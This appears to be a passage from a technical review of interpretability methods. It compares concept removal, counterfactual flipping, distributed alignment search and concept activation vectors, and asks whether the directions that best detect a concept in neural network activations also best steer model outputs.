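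The comparison covers six methods. INLP and RLACE remove the property linearly. RLACE does this by searching for a subspace whose removal makes a linear classifier fail. AlterRep flips the property linearly. The other three, FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, train a nonlinear probe and then make small changes to the activation until that probe predicts the opposite value. The table gives each method's reliability in the final layer of BERT, GPT-2 and three sizes of the Pythia language model, at the intervention strength that gave the best result. The experiments on the two larger Pythia models covered only three of the methods.

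| Method | BERT | GPT-2 | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP (removal) | 0.464 | 0.106 | 0.739 | 0.841 | 0.751 |
| RLACE (removal) | 0.429 | 0.495 | 0.627 | – | – |
| AlterRep (linear flip) | 0.835 | 0.427 | 0.717 | 0.597 | 0.519 |
| FGSM (nonlinear flip) | 0.552 | 0.958 | 0.934 | 0.920 | 0.951 |
| PGD (nonlinear flip) | 0.509 | 0.980 | 0.943 | – | – |
| AutoAttack (nonlinear flip) | 0.514 | 0.970 | 0.938 | – | – |

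Nonlinear flips were the most reliable everywhere except in BERT's last three layers, where AlterRep did better. In BERT's final layer, AlterRep had a completeness of 1.00 and a selectivity of 0.72. INLP had 0.33 and 0.78, and FGSM had 0.89 and 0.40. For every method, a stronger intervention generally increased completeness and reduced selectivity.

Neither removal nor counterfactual flipping is clearly more reliable. The flipping method AlterRep was more reliable than the removal method INLP on BERT and GPT-2, but less reliable on all three Pythia models. Flips succeeded overall because of the nonlinear methods, and the comparison included no nonlinear removal method, so it can't separate the effect of flipping from the effect of nonlinearity. Flips did change the models' choice of verb more, but partly because they aim to reverse the choice rather than make it random. BERT originally chose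 the right verb form 98.62% of the time. A perfect removal would lower that to about 50%, while a perfect flip could lower it to nearly zero.

The nonlinear methods had their largest effect on verb choice at strengths above the most reliable one. At those strengths, completeness was almost perfect but selectivity was much lower, so a researcher who chose the strength with the largest effect on the output would also get more side effects.

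Like any probe, a validation probe shows only what is decodable. Canby and colleagues also keep the validation probes fixed, so a high completeness score for a removal doesn't mean that a new probe would fail, which the refit check tests. The nonlinear methods move each activation differently, so even a very reliable one does not identify a single direction that represents the property.

### Success and coherence in generated text

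When a model writes text, a researcher can use the output to measure both the effect of an intervention and the damage it does. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) did this in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, using 210 open-ended prompts, such as "What is your favorite dad joke?", and ten topics, including coffee, chess and yoga. They measured the effect by the intervention success rate, which is the share of outputs that mention the chosen topic. To measure the damage, they had another language model rate each output's coherence, meaning its grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt. The correlation between these ratings and those of human readers ranged from 0.71 to 0.94, depending on which model wrote the text.

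Bhalla and colleagues plotted success against coherence for GPT-2 small, Gemma2-2b, Llama2-7b and Llama3-8b, because a success rate alone would be misleading. At high strengths, for example, one method made Gemma2-2b write "Yoga" over and over, which counts as a success. The strength settings of different methods aren't comparable, so the researchers also measured the size of each edit as ‖*h*′ − *h*‖/‖*h*‖, the length of the change divided by the length of the original activation.

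The linear probes classified their training and test sentences with 100% accuracy on every model and topic, but making a model bring up a topic took much larger edits with the probes than with the logit lens. The logit lens requires no training and uses the weights with which the model's final layer scores each word. The logit lens and a trained variant, the tuned lens, reached success rates of about 0.5 and 0.6 while keeping coherence within one point of normal. Asking the model to talk about the topic gave a better combination of success and coherence than any of the interventions.

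Bhalla and colleagues attribute the probes' weakness to spurious correlations in the training sentences. The success measure may also favour the logit lens, because it counts mentions of the words that the lens directly makes more likely. The lens could not handle "write in French", because no small set of words represents that concept. Even for simple topics, the probe directions were close to the mean differences but nearly perpendicular to the logit-lens directions. This fits the idea that some directions describe the text so far and others affect the next word.

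### Learning a direction from interchanges

If interchanges are the test of a good direction, a researcher can also search for the direction that performs best on it. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), works in five steps:

1. The researcher states a hypothesis about the network's computation, for example that it stores the number of the subject and uses it to choose the verb.
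2. For many pairs of inputs, the researcher works out which output the network should produce if that stored value came from the source and everything else came from the first input.
3. The search starts from a random direction and performs the interchange on each pair.
4. A loss function measures how far the actual outputs are from the expected ones.
5. Gradient descent adjusts the direction to reduce the loss, while the network's weights stay fixed.

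The result is usually scored by interchange accuracy, which is the share of new pairs for which the output is the expected one. To learn a subspace of *k* dimensions, the search uses a matrix *R* with *k* perpendicular rows of length 1, and the interchange becomes

*h*′ = *h* + *R*ᵀ*R*(*h*ₛ − *h*)

In the two-number example, suppose we hypothesize that the layer stores the value that becomes the output. An interchange from (−2, 0) into (3, 1) should then give −2. The direction (1, 1)/√2 gives 0, so the search would rotate away from it. Two directions give exactly −2: (1, 0), which isolates the first number, and (5, 1)/√26, which points along the whole difference between the two activations and so copies the source completely. A second interchange, from (1, 4) into (3, 1), distinguishes them. It should give 1, and (1, 0) does, but (5, 1)/√26 gives about 1.65. DAS therefore needs varied pairs,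 in which other properties differ as well as the target.

In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Fabien tested a similar method on gender in GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters. The test used pairs of sentences such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is". The method searched for the direction that brought the altered predictions closest to those for the sentence that supplied the gender component. Success was scored as 1 if the log-probability of a test word matched its value for that sentence, and 0 if it stayed at its value for the other sentence.

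Ordinary probe directions did badly on this test, almost as badly as the difference between the output weights for "she" and "he". RLACE did much better, and the learned direction slightly better still. Both also worked on French sentences, although their training data were in English. A direction could score 1 by copying everything that differs between two sentences, so Fabien also measured the directions' effects on tests about politics and facts. Ordinary probes worked better on GPT-2 than they had on GPT-J.

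Fabien later became less confident in the method. It worked much less well on ordinary web text with swapped names and pronouns, while ablating the mean difference still worked reasonably well. Ablating the gender direction also did not consistently reduce bias on standard benchmarks. A direction optimised on a narrow set of sentence pairs may work well for interchanges between such pairs without capturing the concept more generally.

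### An interchange through a dormant pathway

A more basic problem is that even a perfect interchange can work through a pathway the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and demonstrate it with a very small network.

The network takes a number *x* and returns it unchanged. Its middle layer computes the activation (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second number plus the third. The three numbers have different roles:

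- The first equals *x*, but has no effect on the output.
- The second would affect the output, but is always zero. It is dormant.
- The third equals *x* and determines the output.

Suppose the first input is 1 and the source is 5, so the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). The table shows the results of interchanges along four directions.

| Direction | Activation after the interchange | Output |
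|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last direction combines the first and second numbers. Exchanging either number alone has no effect, but exchanging the component along this direction changes the output from 1 to exactly 5. The first number differs between the inputs, and because the direction includes both numbers, the interchange also changes the second number, which affects the output. The third number, which the network actually uses, stays at 1.

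More pairs of the same kind would not reveal the problem, because the interchange along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives exactly the source's output for any *x* and any source. This direction therefore has perfect interchange accuracy, as do infinitely many others, so DAS's objective does not favor (0, 0, 1).

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences in which the model must work out who receives something, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". DAS found a direction inside one of the model's feed-forward layers that could change the model's answer, although earlier research had suggested that the layer plays little part in the task. When they kept only the part of the direction that the layer's output weights can pass on, most of the effect disappeared. A direction in the residual stream, the running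 total to which every layer adds its results, kept most of its effect in the same test.

### The reply, and what remains of the objection

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it, and that the test could therefore reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues themselves consider sound. They also attribute the illusions found in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

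A second small network supports the first argument. Suppose the activation is (*x*, 0.1*x*) and the output is ten times the second number. The activation always lies along the direction (10, 1)/√101, which is a natural choice for representing *x*. But 99% of this direction's squared length comes from the first number, which has no effect on the output, and the second number varies only a tenth as much as the first. A researcher who checked only for a large disconnected part and a nearly dormant one might reject this direction even though it is a good one.

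Exchanging the parts separately distinguishes the two networks. With inputs 1 and 5, exchanging only the second number in this network gives (1, 0.5) and an output of 5, so the part that affects the output already carries the information. In the network of Makelov and colleagues, exchanging only the dormant number leaves the output at 1. A complete interchange in this network also produces (5, 0.5), the activation for a real input, whereas the interchange in theirs produces (3, 2, 1), which no real input can produce because the second number is always 0.

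The second argument is also partly right. Better evaluation can expose an illusory direction, but only if the new examples break the correlation the direction depends on. Suppose the source activation were (5, 0, 1), so that its first number no longer matched its third. The interchange along (1, 1, 0)/√2 would then give an output of 5, when the source's own output is 1. In a real model, the researcher may not know which correlation to break, or may be unable to find inputs that break it.

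The reply therefore weakens the claim that a disconnected part is a sign of an illusion, and leaves open how often illusions occur in practice. The counterexample still stands, since in it an interchange succeeds for every pair of inputs along a direction the network never uses. Such a direction can be acceptable if the goal is only to change a model's output and the side effects are small. Explaining how the model normally computes its output also requires showing that the part of the direction that reaches the output varies with the concept on ordinary inputs.

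## Why can the best classifier point away from the concept?

An intervention measures the effect of whatever direction the researcher chooses, usually one taken from a classifier trained to separate two groups of activations as cleanly as possible. The classifier can give a large weight to an activation value unrelated to the concept, and a step along the classifier's direction can even lower an output that the concept raises.

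### Signal and noise in a classifier's weights

Suppose a layer produces two numbers. The first responds to stripes and to the brightness of the photograph, and the second responds only to brightness. The activations average (1, 0) for photographs with stripes and (−1, 0) for those without. Within each group, both numbers have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8 because brightness affects both.

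A classifier that uses only the first number labels 84% of photographs correctly. Subtracting 0.8 times the second number removes much of the variation due to brightness and raises accuracy to 95%. The best classifier therefore points along (1, −0.8), although stripes shift the average activation along (1, 0), which is 39 degrees away. The second number has the same average with and without stripes, and its weight only cancels noise in the first.

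The general formula is Fisher's linear discriminant:

*w* = Σ⁻¹*d*

Here *d* is the mean difference and Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which lists how much each number varies within a group and how each pair of numbers varies together. If the numbers vary independently, multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides each number's shift by its variance, which gave (4, 1) in the earlier two-number example. If they are correlated, the multiplication also adjusts the weights to cancel shared noise. When both groups follow bell curves with the same covariance and are equally common, no classifier, linear or not, makes fewer errors than the one with these weights.

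In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) showed how to undo this step. They distinguish a classifier's weights, which extract the label from the data, from the pattern, which describes how the data change with the label. Multiplying the weights by the covariance of the activations recovers the pattern. For Fisher's discriminant, whose weights are Σ⁻¹*d*, this gives ΣΣ⁻¹*d* = *d*.

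The researcher can also use the covariance of all the activations together, which changes only the length of the result. In the earlier example, with means of (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and variances of 1 and 4, the overall covariance matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 5). Multiplying it by the classifier's direction (4, 1) gives (9, 9), which points along the mean difference.

### When the derivative has the wrong sign

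In that example, the mean difference is (2, 2) and the best classifier points along (4, 1). Suppose the network's output is a weighted sum of the two numbers with gradient (−0.3, 1). Moving from the average activation without the concept to the average with it changes the output by −0.3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 1.4, but the derivative along the classifier's direction is negative, because −0.3 × 4 + 1 × 1 = −0.2. The gradient is the same for every input, so the TCAV score is 0 with the classifier's direction and 1 with the mean difference.

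A different gradient can favour the classifier. The table compares steps of length 1.

| Gradient of the output | Change between the two means | Step along the mean difference | Step along the classifier direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.3, 1) | 1.4 | 0.49 | −0.05 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

When the gradient is (1, 0), the output depends only on the first number. The classifier relies mostly on that number because it is less noisy, so a step along the classifier's direction changes the output more than an equally long step along the mean difference. If the gradient were equally likely to point in any direction, the two CAVs would give derivatives of opposite sign in 31/180, or 17%, of cases.

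The classifier's direction also depends on the units of the activation. Suppose the next layer multiplies the first number by 10, and the layers after it compensate so that the network still computes the same function. The mean difference becomes (20, 2), the variances become 100 and 4, and the best classifier becomes (0.2, 0.5), with the same accuracy as before. The gradient changes from (−0.3, 1) to (−0.03, 1). Its product with the mean difference is still 1.4, but its product with the classifier's weights is now positive, at 0.494, so the TCAV score for the classifier's direction rises from 0 to 1.

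### Pattern-based CAVs

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, apply the distinction between weights and patterns to CAVs. They predict each number in the activation from the label, rather than the label from the activation, and use the resulting coefficients as the CAV. For a yes-or-no concept, they prove that this pattern-based CAV is the mean difference.

Their first experiment uses two numbers, of which only the first carries the concept. Both contain independent noise of variance σ², and a distractor with variance 1 adds further noise along the direction (sin τ, cos τ). They prove that, among all directions that separate the two means equally well, the one with the least noise has the following ratio of second weight to first:

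*w*₂/*w*₁ = −sin τ cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ)

With τ = 45° and σ² = 0.125, the ratio is −0.8, as in the brightness example. As the independent noise shrinks towards zero, the classifier turns until it is perpendicular to the distractor. The mean difference stays at (1, 0) for every τ because the distractor is the same on average in both groups. In a version with 1,024 numbers and 100 additional distractors, the mean difference again stayed close to the true direction, while the support vector machine's direction did not.

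Pahde and colleagues tested how this affects TCAV by building a linear network whose output does not depend on the concept. Sensitivity along the mean difference was zero for every angle of the distractor. Along the classifier's direction it varied with the angle, so noise unrelated to the concept could have led an analyst to conclude that the concept mattered.

In real networks, the true direction was defined as the difference in activations between two images that differed only in the concept, such as a photograph of a skin lesion with and without a timestamp. Across all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an image classifier, and on three datasets, mean-difference CAVs were closer to this direction than classifier CAVs were. Classifier CAVs were better at separating images with the concept from images without it. Rescaling the activations before training brought the classifier CAVs closer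 to the true direction, but the mean-difference CAVs were still closer.

This measure of alignment favors the mean difference, since the two converge if the concept appears in a random selection of images. It is still a reasonable standard for TCAV, which is meant to estimate how the output would change if the concept were added.

### Tests on birds and on learned shortcuts

Pahde and colleagues used FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds, to create ten classes. They defined each class by a single part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, and chose every other part at random. A network can recognise such a class only by its defining part, so the TCAV score for that part should be far from 0.5. On VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the mean-difference CAVs gave scores at the maximum distance from 0.5, which is also 0.5, while the classifier CAVs gave scores closer to 0.5. On ResNet18,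 every method reached the maximum distance.

However, the distance from 0.5 is the same whether the effect is positive or negative. A score of 0, which would mean that the defining part counts against its own class in every image, is as far from 0.5 as a score of 1. The two-number example above would therefore pass this test with either CAV, even though one of them gives the wrong direction for the effect.

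The model-correction experiments avoid this problem because they measure what the network does after the correction. Pahde and colleagues trained networks on data with a shortcut, either a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images in a skin-cancer dataset or extra brightness in 20% of the hand X-rays from one age group. They then trained each network further with a penalty equal to the squared sensitivity along the CAV, so that the output would stop responding to the shortcut.

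The penalty works only if the CAV matches the change that the shortcut makes to the activation. In the two-number example, changing the gradient from (−0.3, 1) to (−0.25, 1) reduces the sensitivity along (4, 1) to zero. This fully satisfies the penalty, but moving between the two means now raises the output by 1.5 instead of 1.4.

The table shows accuracy on test images that all contain the shortcut. The third column gives the best result from four kinds of classifier.

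| Shortcut and network | No correction | Best classifier CAV | Mean-difference CAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp, VGG16 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Timestamp, ResNet50 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Timestamp, EfficientNet-B0 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Timestamp, Vision Transformer | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Brightness, VGG16 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Brightness, ResNet50 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Brightness, EfficientNet-B0 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
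| Brightness, Vision Transformer | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The large improvement for timestamps on VGG16 is an exception. It came with a small drop in accuracy on images without timestamps, from 0.82 to 0.80. Elsewhere the mean-difference CAV was ahead by at most 0.05, and it had no clear advantage on the Vision Transformer. For band-aids, a shortcut that occurs naturally in the skin images, the best classifier CAV and the mean-difference CAV differed by at most 0.01 on all four networks. Three of these networks had gained little from the correction with any CAV.

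### Backgrounds that come with the concept

The distractors in these toy experiments are independent of the concept, so they cancel out of the mean difference. But photographs of horses often show pasture, and averaging more of them does not remove the pasture from the mean difference.

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how much CAVs depend on such context. They trained probes for 148 objects on activations from ResNet50. For each object, they collected images that the probe wrongly identified as containing it, and trained a second probe to separate these false positives from other images without the object. The second probe was trained without any examples of the object, but it detected the object with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the original probe.

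This result is good evidence that high accuracy does not guarantee a well-aligned CAV. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also report that the two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet", and conclude that the original probes rely heavily on spurious correlations. The similarity is weaker evidence than the accuracy because the false positives are by definition on the positive side of the first probe's boundary, so a second probe trained on them will tend to find the same direction again. If the activations were normally distributed, Fisher's formula would return the first probe's direction exactly, regardless of how well that direction represented the object.

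A more direct test replaced the background of each test image with a random one that did not contain the object. The comparison included CAVs trained on segmentation masks, which mark where the object is in each image, and versions of each method that use the same weight at every position in the image. The table gives accuracies for CAVs trained with 50 examples of the object, where guessing would score 50%.

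| Method | Original background | Random background | Original, same weight everywhere | Random, same weight everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% | 84.8% | 57.1% |
| Mean difference | 80.4% | 53.5% | 82.3% | 53.9% |
| Segmentation masks | 63.3% | 59.0% | 72.8% | 60.7% |

Pasting an object onto an unrelated background creates an unusual image, which may explain some of the drop. But the mask-trained CAVs lost much less accuracy on the same images, so most of the classifiers' drop probably comes from relying on the background. The mean difference did slightly worse than the classifier in both versions. It was also less stable when the background changed, and its CAVs for different objects were more alike.

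These results don't contradict those of Pahde and colleagues, because the two teams studied different kinds of distractor. Suppose one number tracks horses and averages 1 with a horse and −1 without. Another is exactly 1 when there is pasture and −1 when there isn't, and pasture appears in 90% of horse pictures and 10% of the others. The mean difference is (2, 1.6), so pasture gets 80% as much weight as the horse. The classifier's weights depend on the noise:

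- If the horse number has a variance of 0.1 within each group, the classifier's weights are about (20, 4.4), and pasture gets only 22% as much weight as the horse.
- If that variance is 1, the weights are about (2, 4.4), and pasture gets more than twice as much weight as the horse.

A classifier can rely less on the background when the activation contains clearer evidence of the object, but it can also rely on the background more. The mean difference always keeps the average association between the object and its background. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that classifier CAVs became more accurate with more training images, while mean-difference CAVs were already accurate with few images and did not improve. They attribute this to averaging. If 99 of 100 horse pictures contain pasture, the one exception hardly changes the mean, whereas a classifier can adjust its boundary to account for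 it.

The choice of method made less difference to the TCAV scores of a "dog" CAV, computed for each of ResNet50's 1,000 classes. Every method gave higher scores for dog breeds, with about 70% of sensitivities positive, and the scores differed between methods mostly by a small constant shift.

### Entangled concepts

The comparison of horses and pasture suggests that a CAV can carry a second concept, but it is hard to know how strongly two concepts are associated in photographs. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) controlled this association by creating Elements, a dataset of images containing simple objects with a chosen shape, colour and texture. In one version, colour and shape were independent. In a second, triangles were the only red objects, and in a third, objects were red if and only if they were triangles.

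The cosine similarity between the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" rose from one version to the next. In the third, it was almost as high as the similarity between repeated CAVs for the same concept. CAVs for mutually exclusive concepts often had negative similarities, so a step along the "red" CAV also moved the activation away from "blue" and "green".

This affected the TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles". When colour and shape were independent, only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers. When only triangles could be red, "red" had a high score too. Nicolson and colleagues consider this score misleading, because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles and so probably did not use colour. Perfect accuracy makes that plausible but doesn't prove it, since a network could use red as additional evidence for a triangle and still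 recognise triangles of other colours. Repainting the triangles and measuring the change in the output would show whether the network uses colour.

### Different answers in different layers and positions

Nicolson and colleagues also asked whether CAVs from two layers can have the same effect. Let *f* be the part of the network between the layers. Two CAVs *v*₁ and *v*₂ are consistent if adding *v*₁ before *f* always gives the same result as adding *v*₂ after it:

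*f*(*h* + *v*₁) = *f*(*h*) + *v*₂

Provably, this is possible only if *f* is linear apart from a component that repeats with period *v*₁, which is very unlikely in a real network. For stripes in ResNet50, even a *v*₂ optimised to satisfy the equation left an error, although ordinary CAVs came closer to satisfying it than random directions did.

TCAV scores for the same concept and class can therefore conflict between layers. In a network trained on Elements, the CAV for "cross" had a positive influence on one class in one layer and a negative influence in the next, while probes for shape were more than 93% accurate in every layer. Such conflicts occurred in a minority of cases. For 23% of the combinations of concept and class in Elements, and 14% of those tested on ResNet50, the sign of the influence differed from the majority in at least a quarter of the layers.

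Part of this inconsistency may come from using classifiers. The multiplication by 10 in the earlier example is a linear layer, and it reversed the sign of the sensitivity along the classifier's direction but not along the mean difference. When a linear function connects two layers, it maps the mean difference in the first exactly onto the mean difference in the second, so the sensitivity is the same in both. Real layers are not linear, so neither method guarantees that the sensitivity will agree between layers.

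Position can also become part of a CAV. In a convolutional layer, the activation has a set of numbers for each location in the image, and the classifier gives each location its own weights. Nicolson and colleagues trained CAVs on images with stripes only on the left or only on the right, and the largest weights appeared on the corresponding side. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the score for left-hand stripes was high, but the score for right-hand stripes often did not differ significantly from that of random CAVs. This sensitivity to position is useful if the analyst wants to know whether position matters to the network, but it causes errors if the concept examples happen to share a position that the analyst has not noticed. Using the same weights at every location prevents these errors, and it slightly improved accuracy for both classifier and mean-difference CAVs in the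 background test.

### A guarantee for the mean difference

A mathematical argument based on the worst case also supports the mean difference, *d*. Suppose a researcher knows only that an output is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, with an unknown gradient *g*, and that it is higher on average for inputs with the concept than for inputs without it. The difference between these averages is *g* · *d*, so *g* · *d* must be positive. Adding *d* to an activation also changes the output by *g* · *d*, so it raises every output that meets these two conditions.

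No other direction has this guarantee. Scale *d* to length 1, and let *u* be another direction of length 1, at an angle θ of less than 90 degrees from *d*. Now consider the gradient *g* = *d* − *cu*, where *c* is a number between cos θ and 1/cos θ. The products are

*g* · *d* = 1 − *c* cos θ > 0

*g* · *u* = cos θ − *c* < 0

An output with this gradient is higher on average when the concept is present, but a step along *u* lowers it. For example, this happens with the gradient (−0.3, 1) and the classifier direction (4, 1). If θ is 90 degrees or more, the gradient *g* = *d* already gives a product of zero or less. A researcher who knows nothing more about *g* and wants to rule out a change in the wrong direction should therefore use the mean difference.

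The guarantee covers only the sign of the effect. For a given step length, a researcher who knows the gradient can raise the output most by stepping along it. A network trained to detect the concept may well have a gradient close to the best classifier's weights. If the gradient is (4, 1), for example, a step of length 1 raises the output by 4.12 along the classifier's direction and by 3.54 along the mean difference. Steering experiments can test which of these cases is closer to a real language model.

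The guarantee also requires the output to be linear in the activations. If the gradient varies between activations, the output can be higher on average when the concept is present, even though a step along *d* lowers it for many inputs.

The argument also does not separate a concept from whatever accompanies it. The earlier coloured-bar example meets both conditions, so a step along the mean difference for "green" is guaranteed to raise the score for "vertical", even though colour has no effect on that score. Using pairs of images that differ only in colour would avoid this problem.

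## Does the direction that detects a concept best also change the output most?

Even with the guarantee for the mean difference, the classifier's direction could have the larger effect in a real language model. To find out which does, researchers have measured both how well a direction detects a concept and how much it changes what the model writes.

Marks and Tegmark (2023) made an early comparison of probe directions in *The Geometry of Truth*. They trained probes on language-model activations for simple true and false statements, for example about which country a city is in. They then shifted the activations along each probe's direction to see whether the model would treat a false statement as true, or a true one as false. Mean-difference probes generalised to other kinds of statement about as well as logistic regression, but shifting activations along their directions changed the models'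 answers more. The comparison covers only truth, so we can't tell from it how common this difference is.

### Separate rankings for 500 concepts

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared many more concepts, using two layers each of the language models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The training set for each of 500 concepts had 144 short generated texts, half with the concept and half without. The detection test also included misleading texts that use a related word in a different sense. The test measured AUROC, the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

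For the steering test, the researchers added a multiple of each direction to the models' activations while the models answered ordinary instructions. Another language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. The researchers used half of the instructions to choose the best multiple for each method and concept, and the other half to score the method.

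| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The mean difference and the linear probe were equally good at detection, but the mean difference scored more than twice as high on steering. Better detection also did not improve steering with sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features, only a few of which are active for any one input. Choosing the feature that best detected the concept, instead of the one whose description matched it, raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score.

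The detection test may be too easy to separate the best methods. A classifier that used only word counts, and nothing from the model, reached 0.914, so word counts alone are enough to detect many of these concepts. The mean difference and the probe also both score low on steering, far below what Wu and colleagues achieved by asking the model to include the concept.

### A family of directions between the two

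A comparison of two directions leaves open whether one in between would do better. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, therefore tested a whole family of directions:

*w* ∝ (Σ + *k*τ*I*)⁻¹*d*

Here *d* is the mean difference, Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, *I* is the identity matrix and τ is the average within-class variance of the numbers in the activation. The formula adds *k*τ to every variance and then divides by the sum. With *k* = 0, the direction is Fisher's linear discriminant. As *k* grows, the added constant outweighs the differences between the variances, and the direction turns towards the mean difference.

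In the earlier two-number example, the mean difference is (2, 2) and the variances are 1 and 4, so τ is 2.5. The last column of the table uses the gradient (−0.3, 1).

| *k* | Direction | Angle to the mean difference | Correct classifications | Change in output for a step of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 1) | 31° | 87% | −0.05 |
| 1 | (1.86, 1) | 17° | 85% | 0.21 |
| 10 | (1.12, 1) | 3° | 82% | 0.44 |
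| very large | (1, 1) | 0° | 81% | 0.49 |

As *k* increases, detection gets worse and steering gets better with this gradient, but both would get worse with the gradient (1, 0). The order in a real model therefore has to be measured.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers. Sadeghi and Becker had fewer examples than that, so Σ had no inverse and they could not calculate Fisher's discriminant itself. They instead used 13 values of *k* from 0.001 to 1,000, plus the mean difference.

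### Steering with equal side effects

Longer steps also do more damage, so a fair comparison must hold the damage constant. Sadeghi and Becker measured this side effect as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, over 200 neutral sentences, between the model's next-word probabilities with and without the intervention. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and increases as they differ more. They compared all directions at the side-effect level that the mean difference caused at one moderate strength.

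The experiments tested LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B at a layer slightly before the middle. For truthfulness, they used TruthfulQA, a set of questions with true and false answers, and measured how much steering changed the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, they gave the model the start of a Yelp review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and measured how far steering shifted the odds from negative words such as "terrible" to positive ones such as "great".

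Detection was best near *k* = 1 in all six combinations of model and concept, with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering was best at much larger values of *k*. Each range in the table contains the values that the data could not clearly distinguish from the best one. The last two columns give steering effects relative to the mean difference.

| Concept and model | Best *k* for detection | Best *k* for steering | Effect at *k* = 1 | Effect at best *k* |
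|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 1–3 | 316 | 0.21 | 1.01 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 1 | 100–316 | 0.25 | 1.10 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3–1 | 32 | 0.64 | 1.07 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 3 | 32 | 0.76 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3 | 32 | 0.79 | 1.56 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1 | 10–32 | 1.00 | 1.27 |

For the last column, the researchers chose the best *k* on one half of the test data and measured its effect on the other half, so that a lucky choice would not inflate the result.

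For truthfulness, the best detector was a poor steering direction, and no direction was clearly better than the mean difference. For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the mean difference, and directions between the two steered 27% to 56% better.

A simple calculation explains most of the pattern. Suppose only the part of a step that lies along the mean difference affects the output. A direction's effect is then proportional to the cosine of its angle to the mean difference times the step length that the side-effect limit allows. At *k* = 1 the cosine was 0.25 to 0.46, and the limit allowed a step only 1.3 to 1.5 times as long, which is too little to make up for the low cosine. For truthfulness in Qwen, the calculation predicts effects of 0.33, 0.79 and 1.11 at *k* = 1, 10 and 100, and the measured effects were 0.25, 0.80 and 1.12. The calculation underestimates the larger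 effects for sentiment, so other parts of the step must also matter there.

The gap between detection and steering was most extreme in Gemma. Its mean-difference direction for truthfulness had an AUROC of 0.596, little better than guessing, yet adding it to activations still changed the model's preference for true answers. Much of the direction's length lies along components of the activation that have little to do with truthfulness. Variation in those components makes the probe's scores noisy, but steering with the direction still shifts the component related to truthfulness.

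### Other layers and matched texts

Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, with six directions instead of 14. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best directions for steering were closer to the mean difference than the best directions for detection, though in four of these the ranges of best values partly overlapped. The exception was truthfulness in an early layer of LLaMA, where the mean difference did not steer the model at all. The 60 combinations share three models and two datasets, so they are much weaker evidence than 60 independent tests, but they rule out an unlucky choice of layer as the explanation.

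The advantage of intermediate directions was less robust for sentiment. In the main experiment, the probe's activations came from the first 120 words of a review, while the steering prompts contained the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When the researchers also took the probe's activations from the steering prompts, the advantage over the mean difference fell from 31% to 3% in LLaMA and from 56% to 31% in Qwen. In Gemma, a 27% advantage became a 1% disadvantage. The direction at *k* = 1 also became much weaker, with 22% to 54% of the mean difference's effect. Part of the original result therefore came from the mismatch between the two kinds of text.

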